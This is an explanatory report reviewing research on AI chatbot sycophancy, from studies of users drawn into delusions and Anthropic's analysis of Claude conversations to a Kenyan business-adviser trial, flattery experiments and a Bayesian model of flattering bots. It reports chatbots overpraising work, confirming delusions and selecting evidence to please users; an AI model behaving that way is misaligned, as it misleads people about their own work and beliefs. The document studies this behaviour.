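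These figures come from a sample that the researchers say is not representative. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they advertised for participants in a survey about how chatbots might unintentionally cause harm. They collected logs from volunteers who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, and from the Human Line Project, which supports people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Journalists referred some of the participants, and some had already appeared in prominent news stories. The researchers then excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions.

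So the 37.5% figure shows how often chatbots gave this kind of praise to people who became deluded. It doesn't show how often people who get such praise become deluded, which could be far less common. Suppose that one user in 10,000 develops a delusion, that all of them have heard grand praise, and that 20% of all users have heard it too. The chance that a user who hears grand praise develops a delusion is then

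0.0001 / 0.20 = 0.0005,

or 1 in 2,000. These numbers are invented, because the study had no comparison group of ordinary users. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether the chatbots praised these 19 people more than they praise everyone else.

The label is also broader than sycophantic praise for work. It includes messages that gave cosmic importance to the conversation itself, and many of these conversations were about the chatbot. Nine of the 19 logs included discussions of whether AI is sentient. Nine logs, probably including some of the same ones, contained new pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light. Those theories are the closest parallel to Brooks's formula, because the users were overrating their own ideas.

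Moore and colleagues also report that over 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, though elsewhere they put it at over 70%. Both figures include messages that merely summarised what the user had said, as a good listener might. In a check on 560 messages, Gemini's labels matched the human raters' majority label 77.9% of the time. The 37.5% figure could therefore easily be several points too high or too low, but the error would have to be much larger for grand praise to be rare in these logs.

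Praise may also have kept people talking. Claims of grand significance were among the seven kinds of message that best predicted how much longer a conversation would last. Expressions of romantic interest were the strongest predictor, and conversations lasted more than twice as long after them. But this doesn't show that praise made conversations longer, because someone who already thinks he has discovered a new law of physics is likely both to keep talking and to say things that attract such praise.

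The effect of praise is also hard to isolate in individual logs. One participant talked at length with a chatbot about the hallucinogenic drug DMT, misdiagnosed mental health conditions, and new discoveries in mathematics and physics, then tried to found a church. The discussions don't establish that the participant took DMT, and a summary of the log can't show whether illness, drugs or the chatbot's encouragement mattered most. All 19 people also expressed friendship or romantic feelings towards their chatbots. A compliment may be more persuasive from a trusted companion than from a program used only to check grammar.

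### A week of conversations with Claude

A random sample of conversations gives a much better estimate of how common such harm is. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make judgements that did not reflect their own values, or act in ways that did not fit those values.

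One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential of each remaining conversation to distort the user's beliefs, judgements or actions, from none to severe. For conversations with at least moderate potential, it also checked for signs that harm had occurred, such as users saying they had acted on a false belief or expressing regret after following Claude's advice.

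The table shows the main rates. The last column gives the approximate number of conversations each rate implies in a sample of 1.5 million.

| Finding | Share of conversations | About 1 in | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 | 1,140 |
| Signs of a distorted belief | 0.048% | 2,100 | 720 |
| Signs of a distorted action | 0.018% | 5,600 | 270 |

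Anthropic describes severe potential as very rare but points out that even a low rate affects many people. At the same rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 that showed signs of a distorted belief and 18,000 that showed signs of a distorted action. These rates are per conversation, not per person, so a user who returns to the same delusion in ten separate chats can be counted ten times, while one who spends three weeks on it in a single chat would be counted once.

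Sharma, McCain and colleagues think that their rates for actual harm are probably too low. Someone who regrets quitting a job on Claude's advice may never return to mention it, and the researchers could see only one conversation at a time. They also found that the first stage of screening missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. However, when something is this rare, even a few false alarms can greatly inflate the rate. If Opus wrongly flagged signs of a distorted belief in one conversation in 2,000, mistakes could account for nearly all of the 0.048%. The researchers report that over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, which suggests that gross errors were rare, but a rating that is one level off could still put a moderate case among the severe ones.

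The researchers grouped 7,200 Claude conversations that had moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, and identified the main cause of distortion in each group. The most common cause was sycophantic validation, where Claude endorsed what the user already thought, followed by false precision, where it gave specific answers to questions that nobody can answer. In some of the severe cases, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" to tell people that they really were prophets or victims of organised surveillance. In most groups, the conversations escalated as users built on each endorsement.

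The beliefs most often at risk were about what other people thought or felt. Beliefs about the user's own identity and ability were also common, but the study groups these together, so someone who overrates her programming is in the same category as someone who thinks he is a god. The examples of regretted actions in the paper's introduction are messages that Claude wrote and people sent. One kind of regret was the feeling that "it wasn't me". Sending such a message can damage a relationship, but it is very different from resigning or investing savings.

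Ordinary overpraise would barely affect these rates. On the researchers' scale, a sycophantic reply or a failure to correct a small error is mild, and confirming a delusion is severe. If Claude told someone that a mediocre short story was ready for a magazine, Opus would probably rate the potential as mild, or at most moderate. The rates therefore suggest that cases like Brooks's are rare, but they are very weak evidence of how often people submit weak drafts because an assistant praised them.

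About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. This would fit with outside feedback limiting the damage, since programmers often find out quickly whether code works. But the difference may also be due to the study looking for threats to people's values, which most programming questions don't involve.

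Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, so approval was a poor warning sign, as it was for OpenAI. Such conversations became more common among the rated ones between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The researchers could not say why, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

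### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Unlike these two studies, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues) compared people who had a chatbot with similar people who did not. In 2023 the researchers gave about half of 640 small business owners in Kenya access to a GPT-4 adviser through WhatsApp. They gave the others links to business guides, which they expected to have little effect. The businesses included farms, restaurants and clothes shops, and the owners reported their revenue and profits in several surveys before and after.

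The adviser had no clear effect on the average business. Among businesses that had previously performed below the median, those with the adviser did nearly 10% worse than those without it. Among those above the median, the adviser may have improved results by more than 15%, but the evidence for this gain is weaker than the evidence for the loss. After a correction for the number of comparisons, a result at least as large would occur by luck about 2% of the time for the weaker businesses and 9% of the time for the stronger ones.

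Flattery could explain the split if the adviser had flattered the weaker owners more, or if those owners had been more inclined to believe it. The published transcripts contain plenty of mild praise. The adviser answered each question with a numbered list of suggestions, and the owner could type a number to learn more about one. A milk seller whose business was below the median typed "5" for flexible pricing, and the adviser replied, "Great choice". He typed "5" again for new dairy products, and it replied, "Excellent choice". He later reported that he couldn't find a reliable supplier and yoghurt had not worked. The adviser suggested cheese and desserts, and when he chose desserts, it replied "Great choice!" again.

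This praise was almost useless as evidence. The adviser had written all the options itself and would probably have congratulated him on whichever number he typed. But it was just as warm to the owner of a fast-food restaurant whose business was above the median, telling him that he was on the right track and that discussing the ideas with his team sounded like a great plan. Two transcripts are too few to establish how often the adviser praised each group, but they give no reason to think it praised the weaker owners more.

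The difference lay in how the owners used the advice. Otis and colleagues found that weaker and stronger owners asked about similar topics and got similar kinds of suggestions. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, weaker owners were more likely to follow generic advice, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which could raise costs or reduce revenue without solving the underlying problem. Stronger owners tended to choose suggestions that suited their circumstances.

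Suppose an adviser gives every shop the same five suggestions, which would change its profits by +15%, +5%, 0%, −5% and −15% respectively. An owner who recognises the best suggestion gains 15%, one who picks at random gains nothing on average, and one who is drawn to the worst loses 15%. This gap can arise without flattery because the owners differ in how well they judge advice. Otis and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a similar range of suggestions, from harmful ones such as discounts to helpful ones such as renting out new gaming accessories.

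The fast-food owner's transcript shows this kind of judgement. When the adviser suggested unusual dishes, he objected that they would cost more to make and that his customers had low or middle incomes. When it recommended collecting customers' opinions, he pointed out that some customers were passengers in transit whose views might not be typical. The adviser agreed with both objections and changed its advice. He got better suggestions because he already knew what was wrong with the first ones. An owner who knew less would not have got this help, because the adviser left it to the user to find the faults.

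Flattery may therefore have let the weaker owners' mistakes continue, even if it did not cause the split. A candid mentor might have asked the milk seller why desserts would succeed where yoghurt had failed. The adviser did recommend market research and small trials, so its advice was more careful than its compliments. It also had very little information about most of the businesses. Over the whole trial, the typical weaker owner wrote only about 56 words to it and the typical stronger owner about 67, too little for even a candid adviser to spot many bad choices.

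The researchers had warned the owners that the adviser might give incorrect or unhelpful advice and told them to think carefully about what to follow. The owners' familiarity with AI is unclear. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* reports that 80% had never used ChatGPT or any similar tool, but the published data show 36% using ChatGPT at least once a week. Either way, an owner could not have used a general warning to identify which of five plausible suggestions was the bad one.

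The trial could not test flattery directly, because it compared an AI adviser with business guides rather than a flattering adviser with a candid one. The researchers analysed the topics of the adviser's replies, which would not have revealed a difference in warmth. They surveyed owners about matters such as management practices and the quality of the advice they had received, but not about how good the owners thought their own decisions were. A new trial could give all owners the same suggestions and vary only the reply to their choice, with some hearing "Great choice!" and others an honest opinion of how the idea might fail. If each owner also predicted how much the change would earn, researchers could compare the predictions with the actual profits.

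## Whether people discount praise they know to be automatic

The Kenyan milk seller's AI adviser would probably have congratulated him on any number he typed. If he had known this, he should have ignored the compliments and thought only about whether desserts would sell. Psychologists in the 1990s tested whether people can ignore praise they know to be automatic, using programs that could do little more than print compliments.

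Someone who learns that a source praises everybody might like it less, trust it less, or stop believing its praise of her work. She can have one of these reactions without the others. A writer may find an assistant charming and still check every fact it gives her, or distrust it and still feel that her story must be good. Only her belief in the praise is part of her self-assessment, and researchers have measured it much less often than liking or trust.

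### A guessing game with random compliments

In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people played a game with a computer. According to *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children* (Chiasson, 2004), a thesis that repeated part of the experiment, each undergraduate thought of an animal and the computer tried to identify it with yes-or-no questions. It usually guessed wrong, then asked the player to suggest a question that would help it next time.

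One group got no comment on their suggestions, only a prompt to start the next round. The other two groups got praise. The experimenters told one praised group that the computer had compared their suggestions with those of hundreds of other players, and told the other that the feedback was random and unrelated to what they had typed. After 12 rounds, everyone filled in a questionnaire.

Players did not fully discount praise they knew to be random. They answered much like the players who thought the praise was sincere. Compared with players who got no praise, they were in a better mood, enjoyed the game more, thought more highly of the computer and believed that they themselves had done better. Nass and Yen, in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, add that players thought the flattering computer was as smart as the supposedly accurate one, though the experimenters had told them the flattering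 computer could not evaluate anything.

The random praise therefore affected liking, one aspect of trust, and self-assessment. A suggested question is also a small piece of work, so in this respect the experiment resembles feedback on a draft more than most of the chatbot experiments do.

But each group had only about 14 people, so the experiment could have missed a good deal of discounting. For example, if sincere praise had raised people's ratings of their performance by 2 points out of 10 and random praise by 1.2 (invented figures), players would have discounted the random praise by 40%, and an experiment this small would probably have missed it. The ratings were also all self-reports, so they can't show whether the flattered players overrated their questions or the unpraised players underrated theirs.

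A related result makes it less likely that the players forgot the warning or didn't believe it. In a version of the game that Chiasson summarises, the computer criticised some players' suggestions. Those who thought they deserved the criticism felt worse about themselves, while those who knew it was random dismissed it. So people could use the warning, and seem to have used it when the feedback was unpleasant. A writer who treated an AI assistant's feedback the same way would come to overrate her work, even if the praise and criticism were equally unreliable, because she would accept the praise and dismiss the criticism.

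Chiasson's own experiment did not confirm the effect on self-assessment. About 30 adults played a similar guessing game and received either praise or neutral feedback. She did not include a group who knew the praise was random, so the experiment could only test whether a computer's praise has these effects at all. The table shows the adults' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What they rated | With praise | With neutral feedback |
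|---|---|---|
| The computer | 3.71 | 3.31 |
| The computer's feedback | 3.64 | 3.20 |
| How they felt about themselves | 3.77 | 3.40 |
| Their own performance | 3.19 | 3.01 |

Chiasson concluded that praise made the adults happier without affecting their confidence in how they had done. The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. The differences in the first and third rows are more convincing, but they too missed the strict significance threshold she had set. Among the children she tested, praise made no clear difference to any of these ratings. She tested so few adults that she could have missed a moderate effect on how they rated their own performance. The evidence that people believe praise from a computer even when they know it is random therefore comes from only one small experiment, which none of these later studies repeated in full.

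### Liking a flatterer and doubting its answers

Other experiments did find discounting. In *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes*, Eun-Ju Lee (2008) had people play a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. Some got only factual feedback, and others also got praise for their performance. The flattery improved impressions of the computer only among women, and only when the computer used text and a cartoon character rather than a synthetic voice. But it also made people more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less willing to follow its suggestions. Their reluctance to follow suggestions is stronger evidence than a rating of trust, because it concerns what people did with the computer's advice.

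Two further experiments suggest that this suspicion takes effort. In the second, reported in *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?* (Lee, 2010), people found a flattering computer more socially attractive than one that made generic comments, but they doubted its claims more and were more likely to dismiss its answer. The extra doubt disappeared when they had to do another task at the same time. An applicant who reads an assistant's comments while rushing to meet a deadline may likewise know that it flatters people but be too busy to allow for it.

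In Lee's other experiment, flattery made people who scored low on rationality less likely to accept the computer's suggestions, but it had no such effect on people who scored high. One might instead expect careful thinkers to be better at discounting praise.

These players decided whether to believe the computer's trivia answers, which is different from deciding whether to believe its compliments. A player could reject an answer and still think she was doing brilliantly. Rejecting the answer was not necessarily wise either, because a computer that compliments everyone may still give correct answers.

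Flattery can also work on people who see through it. The marketing researchers Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta ran experiments with blatant flattery from someone who wanted to sell something, according to a summary by their university in Hong Kong (HKUST, 2010). In one study in the summary, 55 students received a leaflet full of compliments from an invented department store. The researchers measured the students' instant reactions to the store (implicit attitudes) and their more considered opinions (explicit attitudes). Three days later, they asked the students again what they thought of the store and whether they would buy from it.

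The students corrected for the store's motive when they had time to think, but their favourable first reaction remained. Chan and Sengupta report in their abstract, which appears in the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, that this implicit attitude had more influential consequences than the explicit, corrected one. They also say, in a passage quoted in Neuroscience Marketing's *Flattery Will Get You Somewhere*, that the implicit attitude could have more influence after a delay and hold up better when the store came under attack.

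The students continued to like the store. Chan and Sengupta explain the power of flattery by people's desire to believe good things about themselves, but liking a store more does not show that any of the students thought better of their own taste. The result is more relevant to which assistant a writer goes back to. She may tell herself at first that it praises everybody, but days later remember only that its feedback was encouraging.

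### Praise without an obvious motive

The students had good reason to discount the leaflet, because shops want customers' money. It is less obvious what a machine would gain from a compliment. In *Machine talk*, Chai, Li and Huang (2026) ran five studies of how consumers respond to positive remarks from service robots and human staff. People were more receptive to flattery from a robot but preferred praise from a human. The researchers attribute this to the motives people inferred. Consumers thought human flatterers were serving themselves and humans who gave praise were being kind, but they saw the robots as having no motive.

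Looking for a motive is a reasonable way to judge whether a salesman is sincere, but a poor way to judge whether an AI model's praise is accurate, because training can lead a model to overpraise without any motive. If people discount praise only when they suspect a motive, they will discount an assistant's praise too little. They may also overlook the developer, which has a motive because it benefits when users come back.

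A human-like appearance did not change the motives people saw in the robots. Drawing attention to a robot's thought processes did, and it strengthened people's preference for praise over flattery. Assistants that display their reasoning might therefore arouse more suspicion when they flatter, but this is a guess based on research on robots in shops. Being receptive to a robot's compliment is also closer to liking the compliment than to believing it.

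In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, a study of trust in a chatbot, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars with a version of GPT-4o for about six minutes. The chatbot either paid compliments or kept a neutral, professional tone. Separately, it either took the user's side once it knew their opinion or kept presenting both sides. Afterwards, people rated how authentic the chatbot had seemed by answering questions about whether it was artificial, insincere or pretending in order to please. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

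| Tone | Kept presenting both sides | Took the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Compliments did not make the chatbot seem false when it kept presenting both sides. It seemed least authentic when it both complimented users and adopted their opinion. When it adopted their opinion in a neutral tone, it seemed about as authentic as a complimentary chatbot that kept presenting both sides. In Sun and Wang's analysis, authenticity was associated with trust, which they measured by how reliable and expert people found the chatbot, how attached they felt to it, and whether they meant to keep using it. But compliments also gave people a stronger sense that they were talking to someone, which was associated with higher trust. Compliments could therefore raise trust through this sense, while lowering it by making a chatbot that adopts the user's opinion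 seem less authentic.

The ratings suggest a milder effect than the one described by the University of Florida. Its *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) reports that people could often sense when a chatbot was trying too hard to please them, but all four averages are near the middle of the scale, and the largest gap between them is about half a point. People also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 out of 7 for qualities such as warmth and friendliness and the neutral one 4.81. More lavish praise might have put them off more.

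The neutral chatbot that shifts its position toward the user's is probably the more dangerous one for people asking about their own work. Assistants already give warmer feedback on a text when the user claims to like it. If an assistant did this without effusive praise, a writer would have little reason to suspect that the feedback reflected her own opinion. Sun and Wang's participants discussed cars, though, and did not rate anything they had made.

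### Less trust but the same conviction

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured trust and belief separately in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. Their three experiments involved 2,405 people and concerned quarrels rather than work. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from an online forum whose members had judged the person to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the person's behaviour, then rated how far they themselves were in the right. In the third, participants talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

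| Experiment | Participants | Rise in feeling "in the right" (1–7 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 2.04 |
| Imagined conflict, human or AI label | 801 | 1.53 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.04 |

The last column compares people who got an endorsing reply with people who got a critical one. In the first experiment, half of the replies had a warm, human-like style and half had a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how convinced people were. A writer who tells an assistant to stop gushing may get the same verdict in plainer words. If feedback on work has similar effects, she will find that verdict about as convincing.

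In the second experiment, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told half the participants that a person had written theirs and the other half that an AI system had. Participants who thought the author was human rated the reply's quality 0.64 points higher and the author's integrity 1.09 points higher. But the label made no significant difference to how much the reply changed participants' opinions of their own conduct. People who say they don't trust a chatbot may therefore still be swayed by its flattery.

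The belief also affected what people wrote to the other person in the conflict. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of participants who had heard criticism apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who had heard endorsement.

However, telling people that an AI wrote a reply does not warn them that it flatters, and some may think a machine's reply is fairer. Participants often described the endorsing models as "objective" or "honest", much as people in the political experiments saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased. Those who thought the adviser more objective were more strongly affected by its endorsement. In a separate test of 11 models, Cheng and colleagues found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Telling half the participants about this finding before they read the reply would be a better test of discounting. The researchers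 suggest that such warnings might help.

The experiments also had no group that got a neutral reply, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They therefore can't separate the effect of endorsement from the effect of criticism. For example, if people would have rated themselves 4 out of 7 without advice, and averaged 5 after endorsement and 3.5 after criticism, a third of the difference would come from believing the criticism. The experiments didn't test praise for work either, though endorsing how someone behaved is closer to it than giving an opinion about self-driving cars, because it judges something the person did.

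### How users notice flattery and what they do next

Ordinary users have to discover flattery for themselves, whereas participants in experiments learn about it from the researchers, if at all. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines how users do this, drawing on 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT.

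Many users noticed stock phrases such as "Perfect" or "Absolutely phenomenal question". Others asked another model, reworded their question to see whether the answer changed, or pretended to be somebody else. Some tested ChatGPT on things whose quality they already knew. One user who relied on it heavily for a startup proposed ideas with weak business logic, and its replies supported them all.

The startup founder's test is much more informative than looking for stock phrases because it gives some idea of how often the assistant approves of bad work. To learn whether its approval distinguishes good work from bad, the founder would also have to propose some good ideas and compare the responses. Asking another model is a weaker check, since the models in the marking studies tended to make the same mistakes. Bluntness is not much of a guide either. The founder switched to Grok, a rival chatbot,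 and was impressed when it called an offensive joke rude, but a chatbot can object to a joke and still praise a hopeless business plan.

Many users who noticed the flattery tried to prevent it. About 8% of the discussions concerned instructions for making ChatGPT less sycophantic. Others skipped the compliments, and one wrote that their eyes now jumped to where the real content began. Skipping the compliments works if the rest of the assessment is honest, but not if the assistant has also left out the draft's main fault.

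Noshin and colleagues estimated that about 1.3% of the discussions mentioned a loss of trust and about 0.26% of users worried that flattery gives people an inflated view of themselves. These estimates are rough because they come from keyword searches. They also cover only people who chose to post about ChatGPT, and someone who warns that it makes others think they are geniuses is not reporting a change in her own self-assessment.

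In one post, which Noshin and colleagues reworded to protect privacy, a user said ChatGPT's praise had convinced them that a project would succeed. After hearing from many others that the chatbot was designed to please people, the user felt foolish, lost all motivation and gave the project up. The post doesn't show whether the project was any good, so giving it up may have been the right decision.

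The fact that praise was automatic is not evidence that the work is bad. Suppose someone thought her project had a 40% chance of success before she asked ChatGPT, and its praise raised this to 80%. If she then learns that it would have praised anything, she should go back to 40%. If she drops to 10%, she has overcorrected. Going back may be hard, because after months of encouragement she may not remember what she thought at the start, and some of her reasons for optimism may have come from the chatbot.

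A disillusioned user can also dismiss praise that she deserves. GPT-5.4 gave too much praise to undeserving messages but more to deserving ones, so its reactions carried some information. A writer who has caught an assistant praising a bad plan may ignore it when it correctly rates her second draft above her first, or abandon a good story because only a chatbot praised it. Ideally, users would discount praise only as much as the assistant's record justifies, but few know that record. The Reddit posts suggest that people often learn about the flattery from one ridiculous compliment, which can show that an assistant overpraises but not how often.

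## A mathematical model of a user who knows the chatbot flatters

Allan Brooks came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him, but he went on believing in his formula. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) ask in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* whether people like him are simply reasoning badly. They built a mathematical model of a chatbot user who makes no reasoning mistakes. Even this user sometimes becomes almost certain of something false, though far less often if she knows that the chatbot may flatter her.

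### One round of the conversation

The model concerns a single claim that is either true or false, and a user who is unsure which. Chandra and colleagues use the safety of vaccines as their example. This report's example is a writer who wonders whether her manuscript is good enough to publish, to which the same mathematics applies. Suppose the manuscript is not good enough, but the writer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it is. Each round then has four steps.

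1. The writer tells the bot what she thinks. If she is 70% sure that the manuscript is good enough, she says so in 70% of rounds and says the opposite in the other 30%.
2. The bot finds two pieces of evidence, perhaps one about the plot and one about the dialogue. Each has a 3/5 chance of being favourable if the manuscript is good enough and a 2/5 chance if it is not.
3. The bot reports one item. In an impartial reply it picks one of the two at random. In a flattering reply it gives whichever item best supports what the writer has just said.
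4. The writer revises her opinion by Bayes' rule.

An unsuspecting writer assumes that every reply is impartial. On that assumption, a favourable item is 1.5 times as likely if the manuscript is good enough than if it is not (3/5 divided by 2/5), so each one multiplies her odds that it is good enough by 1.5. One favourable item takes her from 50% to 60% sure, and a second takes her to 69%. An unfavourable item divides the odds by 1.5, so one of each leaves her where she began. When she has seen twelve more favourable items than unfavourable ones, her odds are about 130 to 1 (1.5¹²), and she is more than 99% sure.

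The flattering bot supports whatever she says, even that the manuscript is bad, and has no plan to convince her of either view. But when she says that the manuscript is good, flattery makes her more likely to hear favourable evidence. An impartial bot would give her a favourable item 40% of the time, since the manuscript is in fact too weak. A flattering bot that reports only true evidence would do so 64% of the time, because it fails only when both items are unfavourable (3/5 × 3/5 = 36%). A flattering bot that can invent evidence always has something favourable to report. Each favourable item also makes her more likely to say next time that the manuscript is good, which leads to more favourable replies.

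### A hundred rounds

Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations of 100 rounds, varying the share of flattering replies from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They ran 10,000 conversations at each setting and counted those in which the user at any point became at least 99% sure of the false belief. The table summarises the results for four combinations of user and bot. "Raised" means that such conversations were significantly more common than with a bot that is always impartial.

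| User | Bot that may invent evidence | Bot that only selects true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuspecting | Raised from a flattery rate of 10%, reaching 50% of conversations when every reply flatters | Lower, but still raised from a flattery rate of 10% and rising with it |
| Informed | Below about 1.5%; raised at flattery rates of 10–50%, then falling | Below about 1.5%; raised from a flattery rate of 20% and rising with it |

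Bad luck misleads a few users even when the bot is impartial. With the paper's figures, the chance that favourable items ever get twelve ahead of unfavourable ones when the manuscript is weak is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

At the other extreme, a bot that always flatters and can invent evidence gives the unsuspecting writer no information about her manuscript. Half of such writers become sure that their manuscripts are good enough, and the other half become just as sure that theirs are not. The second group is right, but has no better grounds for its belief than the first.

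To separate the effect of flattery from that of unreliability, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that invents evidence at random, regardless of what the user says. It misled unsuspecting users less often than the flattering bot did at every rate above zero. If it invented every reply, the paper's settings imply that about 23% of users would reach 99% confidence in the false belief within 100 rounds, compared with 50% for the flattering bot. The flattering bot misleads more users because its replies depend on what the user says and then influence what she says next.

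The simulated user is also less hopeful than many real writers. She starts out 50% sure that her manuscript is good enough, and she often tells the bot that it isn't. A writer who said in every message that she thought her manuscript was good would get only favourable replies from a bot that always flatters and can make things up. After twelve rounds, she would be over 99% sure that it was good enough.

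### What the informed writer can work out

The informed user knows how flattering replies work but not how often the bot gives them. She first treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then revises her estimate of the rate along with her opinion of the manuscript. On average, her final estimate of the rate is higher for bots that flatter more.

How she should respond is easier to see if she knows the rate exactly. The next table, calculated from the paper's likelihoods, is for a writer who thinks her manuscript has a 50% chance of being good and has just told the chatbot that it is good. It shows what she should think the chance is after one reply.

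| The bot | After a favourable item | After an unfavourable item |
|---|---|---|
| Always impartial | 60% | 40% |
| Flatters half the time, may invent | 53% | 40% |
| Always flatters, may invent | 50% | Never happens |
| Flatters half the time, true items only | 58% | 37% |
| Always flatters, true items only | 57% | 31% |

Praise from a bot that invents evidence half the time should move her by only 3 points instead of 10. But she should give its criticism full weight, because a flattering reply would never contradict her. Criticism from a bot that always flatters but never lies is even more informative, because it means the bot had nothing good to report.

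A bot that flatters nearly all the time and invents its evidence is not very dangerous to her. It agrees whether she says the manuscript is good or bad, so she soon notices and stops learning from it, and her opinion stays near 50%. A bot that flatters in 30% of its replies is harder for her to guard against. Most of its replies are honest, so she is right to learn from it, but she can't tell which ones are flattery. In an unlucky conversation, the honest replies also happen to be favourable, so the bot looks impartial and she gives its flattery nearly full weight.

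Flattery is harder to detect when the bot selects true evidence than when it invents evidence. If the manuscript is weak and the writer says it is good, a flattering reply made of selected evidence contains a favourable item 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial reply. If the bot can invent evidence, the figures are 100% and 40%, so the writer could tell the two kinds of reply apart much sooner. Even when the bot always flatters, selected evidence carries some information, so a perfect reasoner has no reason to ignore it. Chandra and colleagues found, surprisingly, that the truthful flatterer misled informed users more often than the one that could lie, which they explain by the difficulty of detecting it. A developer that stops its assistant from making things up will therefore not stop it from misleading writers about their work.

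Actual assistants are hard to place on the mathematical model's scale. Chandra and colleagues cite a measurement of 50–70% for several leading assistants, but only as an order of magnitude. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excess-praise rates of 12–15% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are within the range where flattery still harms an informed user if the bot can invent evidence. The comparison is loose, because a reply can contain too much praise even if the bot didn't pick its evidence to please the user.

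### How large the remaining risk is

"Still at risk" can overstate the danger. Suppose 1,000 informed writers have good manuscripts and 1,000 have bad ones, and they use bots of every flattery rate in equal numbers. These writers reason perfectly and know how common each kind of bot is, so when they first become 99% sure that a manuscript is good, they are right at least 99% of the time. At most 1,000 writers can be right, so no more than about ten can be wrong. Averaged over all the bots, at most about 1% of writers with bad manuscripts ever become 99% sure that they are good, however the bots select their evidence. This limit doesn't apply to the unsuspecting writer, because she is wrong about how the bot chooses its replies.

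Chandra and colleagues point out that a small increase in risk can still affect many people when a chatbot has a billion users. A 99% confidence threshold is also very demanding. Most writers would send a manuscript to a publisher with much less confidence, and flattery can influence an informed person far more if she acts at a lower threshold.

The economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must report the outcome honestly. The investigation that gets him the most convictions points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty and 30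 innocent people. When the investigation points to guilt, the judge correctly puts the chance of guilt at 50% and convicts. She therefore convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The judge's beliefs are right on average, since 60 cases at 50% and 40 at zero average out to 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit on how such a persuader can change a perfect reasoner's beliefs. A writer who submits a manuscript whenever she thinks it is at least as likely to be good as bad is like the judge. If 30% of her manuscripts are good, an adviser that praised all the good ones and three sevenths of the bad ones could get her to submit 60% of her manuscripts, even if she knew exactly how it worked.

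Chandra and colleagues make this comparison, but the bot differs from the prosecutor in that it supports whatever the user last said instead of seeking a particular verdict. The informed user also has to estimate how often the bot flatters, whereas the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

### People who do not reason perfectly

Chandra and colleagues describe their model as an upper limit on how well people can resist a flattering chatbot. They argue that if even a perfect reasoner can go wrong, it is unsurprising that ordinary people do.

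An experiment from before the chatbot era supports this. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) paid people for accurately estimating the average of six numbers, each drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them the remaining numbers that fitted their guess, but left out some or all of the others. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could begin, so their position was much like that of an informed user of a truthful flatterer.

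Suppose someone sees 130, guesses "above 100", and is then shown 110, 130 and 150, while two other numbers stay hidden. The four visible numbers average 130. But the hidden ones must be below 100, so each is 70 on average, and the best estimate is 110. Many participants ignored the hidden numbers and averaged what they could see. Reminding them to think about the hidden numbers reduced this neglect by about half, which suggests that they could make the correction but often didn't think to. A writer might similarly benefit from asking what an assistant has not praised.

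But real people don't always do worse than the model. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make choices such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. The participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot first. The ordinary chatbot flattered them and gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet it moved their choices away from their initial leanings, narrowing the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. It also made them slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

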